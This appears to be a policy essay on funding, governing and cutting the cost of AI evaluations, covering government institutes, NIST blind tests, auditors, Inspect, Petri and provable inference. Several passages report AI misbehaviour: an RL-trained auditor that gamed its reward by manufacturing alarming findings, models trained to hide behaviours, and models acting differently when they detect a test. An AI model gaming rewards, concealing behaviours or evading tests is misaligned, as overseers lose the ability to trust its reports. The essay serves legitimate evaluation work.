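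British ministers also control what AISI studies. A 2025 ministerial letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programmes would cover. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination therefore can't expect much help from the world's best-equipped government tester. In 2026 a minister said AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move may help AISI get attention inside government, but it would also bring AISI closer to politicians who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

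Neither AISI nor CAISSI can make a company cooperate. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. The MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). AISI could not have blocked the release whatever it found, so this is more an argument for stronger powers than a criticism of its tests.

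The terms of voluntary testing can be secret too. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. Without them, the public can't tell whether a participating company gave the government its strongest model, or how long the government had to test the model it received.

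Governments may also come to depend on gifts from the companies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will mainly use AI to detect biological threats, not evaluate AI systems, but ministers may still hesitate to confront two companies that supply up to twice as much as the Treasury, if the credits are valued at list price. IFP's proposed NIST foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could support work at CAISSI, would need strict rules to avoid the same problem.

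Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise funding for the centre, although Congress would still have to approve the money separately (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results, with narrow exceptions for security, would address this year's problems more directly.

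### How NIST's blind tests work

In July 2026 another part of NIST launched a programme that anyone can ask to join. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on data their developers have never seen. NIST (2026) describes two groups of participants, data providers and model providers, and the process goes roughly as follows:

1. A data provider offers NIST an original dataset that nobody else can get, with a useful task to perform on it. In the early phases, NIST chooses among offers by how easy they are to add and how much difference they would make.
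2. NIST writes a test plan, sets the scoring method and keeps the data in a closed environment.
3. A developer accepts the participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.
4. NIST runs each model on the hidden data and scores them all in the same way.
5. NIST publishes the model's name, its scores and their margin of uncertainty on a public leaderboard. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its own task without having to run the test.

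The programme started with three tests in which the model receives text and images and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human DNA and 3,000 on spotting public safety emergencies in images. If a model made errors in 5% of the DNA trials, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. The 3,000 safety trials would be just enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, but only if the model made no errors.

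AITE launched with results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates because progress depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a score on these few tasks doesn't predict performance on others, and that NIST doesn't endorse any product it tests.

NIST's rule of posting results for every submitted system is valuable because a company that enters AITE has to accept publication before it knows its score, so it can't pick the best of several reports. But companies can choose not to enter, which makes AITE better suited to showing that a good system is reliable than to exposing a bad one. For example, a union could offer NIST a set of matched job applications, but a recruitment company that expected to do badly would be unlikely to submit its tool.

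Blind testing is also harder when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer receives the questions the first time a tester uses them, and the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them. NIST protects submitted data and models as controlled information, but a company may still be reluctant to submit its most valuable weights.

### Benchmarks as a public good

Secret test sets become less useful over time even if nobody leaks them. Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark score as a model's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise. They divide the noise by the benchmark's validity, which measures how well its questions distinguish between the best models. If validity halves, the noise doubles, so a typical error of 2 points becomes 4, and a 3-point lead that was once meaningful could easily be due to chance.

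In one model, how much a test question counts depends on how close its difficulty is to what the best AI systems can do. It counts for less the more it has leaked or developers have trained for it, so a question of ideal difficulty that has half leaked counts as half a question. Questions can also become too easy within a couple of years. AI systems scored above the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, about eighteen months after its release.

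Esposito and Zhang call for sustained public or quasi-public investment in benchmarks, with independent governance, because private producers spend too little on keeping them up to date. A public benchmark institute of this kind would employ experts to write questions, check whether old ones had leaked and retire those that no longer distinguished between models. Because it would not sell models, it would have little reason to choose questions that favoured one developer.

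A single country might still spend too little. If a fifth of a benchmark's value went to people in Britain, a British government that counted only their benefit would spend just 4% of the ideal amount, the same as the private producer in the earlier example who captures a fifth of the value. Several countries could share the cost, as they already do when their AI institutes run joint tests.

IFP is more optimistic about upkeep, and expects government tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move to other work after building them. Both views may be right about different tests. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon needs to detect a fixed level of danger, which doesn't become harder to detect as models pass it, while a test that ranks the best models needs new questions every time they improve. An institute that did much ranking would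 have to keep spending the $24.6 million a year that IFP estimates for developing evaluations and standards.

The AI industry can still write the test when the funding is public. In October, Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. It should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so Scale AI wrote a test that could affect both its part owner and that owner's rivals. Independent chemists could reduce this concern by reviewing the questions and scoring.

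### Private auditors under a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues argue for a system of private auditors, some of them nonprofits, so that auditing doesn't rely entirely on governments' technical skill, staff and speed. Policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the nonprofit could change its methods as quickly as a private organisation. Governments could also increase demand by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy.

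Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. The board isn't bound by the federal pay scale, which partly answers the objection about salaries. Its inspections also show why private auditors need an overseer. In 2023 its staff found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits on purpose, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

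The history of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board suggests that a nonprofit overseer is still subject to political pressure. In 2025 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, asked the board's chair to resign, and House Republicans tried to abolish the board. An AI equivalent would face similar pressure, though a president would find it harder to silence a dozen private auditors than a single government centre.

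Having several auditors also reduces the damage when one makes a mistake. If a government institute finds 60% of serious flaws and nobody else is allowed to look, 40% go undetected. A second tester that independently finds 60% would reduce that to 16%. The benefit is smaller if both testers use the same methods or hire from the same companies, so a government that accredits auditors should avoid making them all work the same way.

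A small public institute could combine the two approaches by repeating a sample of private audits, as Duflo and colleagues' staff did in Gujarat. If private auditors carried out 20 basic audits a year and the institute repeated one in five, the four repeats would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices, at most a quarter of CAISSI's current budget. The institute would need the same access the auditors had, so companies would have to grant it in advance or a law would have to require it.

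### Facilities outsiders can use themselves

Public computing programmes let outsiders choose their own questions. The US National AI Research Resource gives American researchers free computing, and the National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since 2024. Many outside evaluators are eligible, because universities and nonprofits can apply and the pilot's early priorities included testing and validating AI systems. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the foundation launched a new centre in September 2026 to widen access.

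When the pilot began, OpenAI promised it up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. METR's investigators would have used up those credits in 15 days. Split equally among 100 projects, the credits would give each $10,000, about enough to run PaperBench once. That is useful for checking a published score but far too little for testing every new model.

Other American programmes offer evaluators less for now. In October the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities that will build and share large computers for scientific research (Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). Researchers at those universities may benefit, but the plan gives no priority to evaluation or to outside groups. California is still planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A 2025 law required a group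 of experts to design it and recommend who should be able to use it, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The group could recommend reserving time for community groups and evaluators, but the legislature would still have to fund the machines.

Researchers and small companies in the UK can apply for time on Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025. AISI, which tests AI systems on the public's behalf, has priority access to the national programme that includes Isambard-AI, ahead of members of the public who want to run their own tests. The EU's "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, have offered small companies up to 50,000 processor-hours through a fast-track scheme. At $1.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face used for MLE-Bench, that time is worth $75,000, which would cover the processor costs of 27 passes of the benchmark. A union or consumer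 group would probably have to apply with a university or a company.

Processor time helps most with models whose weights are public. An evaluator can run such a model thousands of times on a public computer and use it to grade other models' answers. To test a closed model, the evaluator still needs credits or access to the developer's endpoint, which these programmes rarely provide.

A public institute with access to unreleased models could run tests on them for outsiders. Astronomers who don't own a telescope apply for time on a public one, and a panel chooses the best proposals. Outsiders could likewise send AISI their test questions and scoring rules, and AISI could run them without giving anyone else access to the model. At $1.84 a run, a proposal that needed 1,000 runs would cost $1,840. Five hundred such proposals a year would cost $920,000, a little over 1% of AISI's budget, plus the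 staff time to choose and check them.

AISI would need the developers' permission to let outsiders choose the questions, and they might refuse. The EU's AI Office could act without their agreement by appointing an outsider as one of its independent experts, but only to check compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or to investigate a systemic risk. A union would still need another way to test a recruitment tool.

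## Cheaper tests, open tools and shared results

Testers who can't get a grant or time on a public computer can still cut costs by asking fewer questions, reusing other people's results or automating some of the work. Most of these methods are free, but they save the most on tests that were already cheap.

### Asking fewer questions

In 2022 Stanford researchers released HELM, a broad set of tests for language models. Running it on 30 models took about $100,000 of tokens and computing. Researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking, according to Hugging Face's article on testing costs.

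One way to choose which questions to keep comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates. It gives each model an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The chance of a right answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The amount a question reveals about ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a question with a = 2 and matching difficulty, this amount is 1. If the question is two units too hard, p falls to 2% and the amount to 0.07, because nearly every model of that ability gets it wrong. If the difficulty matches but a is only 0.5, the tester needs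 16 such questions to learn as much as from one matched question with a = 2. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some strong models fail questions with a low a. This can be a sign of a mistake in the answer key.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) applies this theory to several popular tests, including MMLU, a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The method groups questions that earlier models answered in similar patterns, keeps one from each group and uses a new model's answers to those questions to predict its score on the rest. With 100 questions, the prediction is off by about 2 percentage points on average.

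A plain random sample does nearly as well. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, about 330 random questions give the same average error. Encarnación and colleagues used random samples when they compared ChatGPT's website with its API. They calculated that they needed at least 197 questions from each benchmark to detect a small difference, roughly that between 50% and 60%. They drew 198 from one and 203 from the other. They still had to repeat each question, because the model gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of them.

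Another method, Flash-HELM, gives every model a cheap, rough test and then tests only the top scorers thoroughly. If a full test of each of HELM's 30 models costs about $3,300, rough tests of all 30 at 1% of that price would cost about $1,000, and full tests of the best five about $16,700. The total would fall from about $100,000 to less than $18,000. This suits a buyer looking for the best model, but it is less useful to someone contesting a recruitment tool that runs on a cheap, low-ranking model, because Flash-HELM would test that model least.

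Small tests are also poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on 1 question in 1,000, a 14,000-question test should catch about 14 failures, while a 100-question test has a 90% chance of catching none. Choosing questions by how well they separate models can make this worse, because it tends to drop questions that almost every model gets right, and a safety test may consist mainly of those.

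For agents, the savings fall to a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method behind that figure keeps only tasks that agents have completed 30% to 70% of the time in the past, which are the most informative under the formula above. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, it would cut the most expensive pass from $1,610 to between $460 and $805. Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they contain few tasks (PaperBench has 20), and each run is long and depends partly on luck. The method also drops tasks that agents almost never complete, which a government institute needs when looking for a new hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's article, there is no known general way to shrink tests in which the agent trains models.

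### Paying once for the same test

Hugging Face's article describes an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist all paying for overlapping runs of the same tests. If each ran PaperBench on the same model for $9,500, they would spend $38,000 in all. If the first to run it published the agent's full attempts, the other three could check the grading with a small model for $1,320 each, which would reduce the total to $13,460, a saving of 65%.

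Checking the grading doesn't show that the first buyer ran the agent honestly. The other three could rerun six randomly chosen papers, two each, for another $2,850. If the first buyer had faked the results on 5 of the 20 papers, the reruns would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The other three would then have to work out whether a different result meant cheating or bad luck, because agents are inconsistent.

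The EvalEval Coalition created Every Eval Ever, a standard format for test results, to make this kind of sharing easier. It includes software that converts records from common testing programs and checks that they are complete. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection. Full records can also reveal problems that don't show up in a score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard examined its records and found errors in the test environment in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks. In December 2025, it also removed a set-up for τ-bench that was found to have leaked data.

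Hugging Face's article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all methods of shrinking tests combined. This seems too optimistic for agent tests, where using a result twice halves the cost and dropping tasks saves at least as much. But sharing also works for tests that train models. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark from 2019, is a published table of results from training neural networks, which took more than 100 years of processor time. Other researchers could look up results that would each have taken from one hour to more than 100 hours of processor time to produce.

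A table like that stays useful because the networks in it don't change, but results for a commercial chatbot can go out of date with its next update. The first buyer also gains little by sharing results, so funders may have to make sharing a condition of their grants.

### Free testing software

In 2024 the UK's AISI released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. It sends tasks to a model, supplies any tools the model needs, scores the answers and records each step. A companion library offers more than 100 ready-made tests, and a tester can switch models by changing a single setting. Inspect doesn't lower the price of tokens, but if an engineer earning $100 an hour would otherwise spend four weeks writing similar software, it saves $16,000, which is more than the tokens would cost for 500 agent runs of 50 steps each at Opus 4.1's prices.

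*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2025) compared 435 audit tools with the needs of 35 auditors interviewed for the study. It found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but said that auditors also need help with other work, from discovering harms to pressing for change. For example, a tester with access to a recruitment system could use Inspect to submit thousands of paired job applications, but Inspect would not help rejected applicants find out that an employer had used the system, or find one another.

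### AI models as auditors

AI models can also do some of the work of inventing test conversations and reading the results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that runs on Inspect and uses three models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains the process:

1. A person describes a situation in a paragraph, or picks one of more than 170 that come with the program.
2. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools. It talks to the target model for up to 30 turns, and can go back and try another approach.
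3. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 measures, such as flattery, and cites the messages that support each score.

AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, Anthropic reports.

Meridian Labs warns that running every scenario involves "a non-trivial API spend" but doesn't give a price. Suppose a conversation has 30 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the auditor and target models both take the whole conversation so far as input every turn, and the judge model takes it once. Each conversation would use about 960,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. Running 170 of them would cost about $2,800 at Opus 4.1's undiscounted prices for all three models, or $18 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The higher figure is less than the price of two days' work from a lawyer who charges $200 an hour.

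AI auditors still miss many hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to avoid admitting it. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri lowered its success rate to 30.9%.

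The agent had a generous ten guesses, and the researchers had told it that there was something to find. Repeating an audit would help less than the averages suggest. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find 89% of the behaviours, but the agent's success rate varied by behaviour. With chat alone, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Auditors may therefore find more by trying a second tool than by repeating the first.

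Tools that examined the models' internals did worse overall than the best black-box tools, which is encouraging for outsiders. However, the best tool needs the target to continue raw text, and most companies' chat interfaces don't allow that. In a related technique, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's answer. Meridian Labs has switched this off by default because many leading models no longer permit it.

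Training can make a cheap auditor better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. In their first attempts, they rewarded the auditor for alarming results or for naming the hidden behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations. They also had to include models without hidden behaviours in the training to keep false alarms rare.

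False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 1 model in 100 hides a serious problem and an auditor detects it 58% of the time. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the sound models, only about one alarm in ten will be real. If the auditor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, about half the alarms will be real.

Running more audits doesn't always add much evidence. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering training data, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of failure. That made 1,500 audits of each version of the model, but scores for the same kind of failure tended to be similar. If their correlation were 0.1, the 1,500 audits would contain about as much information as 138 independent ones. After allowing for this clustering, the paper claimed that its filter did better than cutting the data in half, but not that it did better than leaving the data unfiltered.

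AI models can also check the tests for mistakes. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), all five models found a fault in a biology task that human experts had missed. The task was to find all the genes that met a condition, but the program that produced the official answer silently left out two samples. In another task, an expert had added a formatting rule for the answer that wasn't needed for grading. Models and experts together should therefore catch more mistakes than either would alone.

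### Borrowing a model from the company under test

*Alignment Forecasting* used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both the auditor and the judge of another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and the two models may share blind spots. A company that supplies the auditor model can also see the test conversations as they pass through its computers. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which a thorough audit is likely to do.

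The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall in Anthropic's first trial of Petri, which covered 14 models. GPT-5's good result is some reassurance that Anthropic didn't favor its own model, and anyone can repeat the trial because the program is public. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral. But each user still has to choose one model as auditor and another as judge.

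A tester can use two judges from different companies and read the conversations they disagree on. If they disagreed on 15% of 170 conversations, reading those at 15 minutes each would take about six and a half hours. The tester should also read a few conversations the judges agree on, in case both are wrong. Running a judge with public weights on the tester's own computer would keep the conversations private and remove the risk of losing access to the judge halfway through.

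Developers keep an advantage over outside testers even when both have the same software. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they detect a test. The latest version of Petri has an add-on, Dish, that makes tests more realistic by using the real product's instructions and surrounding software. The developer has access to these, but outsiders testing a closed product usually don't.

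### Proving which model answered

Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to customers, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that could solve this problem. A company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that matches only one set of weights. It can later produce a mathematical proof that those weights generated a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

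Pogorelec reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Making the proofs takes about 72 times the processor time of running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load Anthropic tested. But a company wouldn't need to prove every answer. If an auditor picked 1 answer in 1,000 at random afterwards, the proofs would add about 7% to the processor time. For a million answers, the auditor would check 1,000, which would almost certainly expose a company that had used a cheaper model for 1% of the answers.

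FlashProve can't yet support such a check on a real chatbot. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, notes that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks just one. FlashProve also can't check the random choices that make a chatbot's answers vary. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises the more basic objection that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models that use ordinary decimal arithmetic. The two versions sometimes choose different words, so an honest company might be unable to prove that an answer really came from its model.

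Another option, Sable, can prove a whole answer, including the random choices, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, or $192 for 3,000 requests. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public. Sable has proved requests of up to 16,384 tokens, but an agent's record can reach 50,000 tokens in 50 steps.

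Song's system lets a company keep its normal software and checks a random sample of the calculations. At the default setting, a company could skip almost half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to certify a private model's test results. A developer could prove its score without releasing the weights, but could still choose a favourable test or train the model on the questions. Companies would also have to publish a cryptographic commitment voluntarily, unless a regulator required it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggests enforcing the use of approved models as one purpose. A proof identifies a model without showing that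 it is safe, so a regulator would still have to decide which models to approve.

### When public tests leak into training

Sharing a test makes its questions more likely to end up in training data, and the same number of leaked questions inflates scores more on a small test. Suppose a model would normally answer 70% of questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30 specific questions. If a 100-question test contains all 30, the model's expected score rises to 79%. On a 14,000-question test, the same leak adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

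Benchmark makers can guard against this by holding back some tasks. Hugging Face's article cites a study of 17 agent benchmarks, seven of which held back no tasks. Five others held back tasks that were too similar to the public ones to show whether an agent could handle new situations.

A tester can publish the software and scoring method but draw a fresh random sample of tasks from a large private pool each time. The government's secret test sets work similarly. Shared records are harder to protect, because an agent's full attempt usually reveals the task and often the answer. Owners could release the records only to approved evaluators until the test is retired, but a newcomer might then have to pay to repeat the runs. Petri partly avoids the problem because its auditor writes a new conversation each time. A developer could still train a model to behave well in the public scenarios, but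 a tester can write a new scenario in a few minutes.

### What is left to pay for

| Cost | What lowers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question tests | Small samples, by a factor of 100 or more for rankings | Thousands of questions for claims about rare failures |
| Agent runs | Dropping very easy and very hard tasks; shared records | Repeated runs, new models and the hardest tasks |
| Engineering | Inspect and its library | Connecting the software to unusual products |
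| Inventing and reading conversations | Petri and similar auditors | Investigating alarms and looking for what the auditor missed |
| Expert-written questions | Sharing them, until they leak | Writing replacements |
| Access | Nothing, though proofs could show which model a company serves | Permission, internal records and unreleased models |
| Legal help | Very little | Lawyers, expert witnesses and the risk of paying the other side's costs |

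These savings matter least to evaluators who spend most of their money on staff. If an American testing centre with the $84 million budget that IFP proposed cut its $5.7 million computing bill by a factor of 3.5, it would save about $4.1 million, or 5% of its budget. A university group that relied on volunteers and only wanted to rank a few agents could cut a $10,300 token bill to about $2,900.
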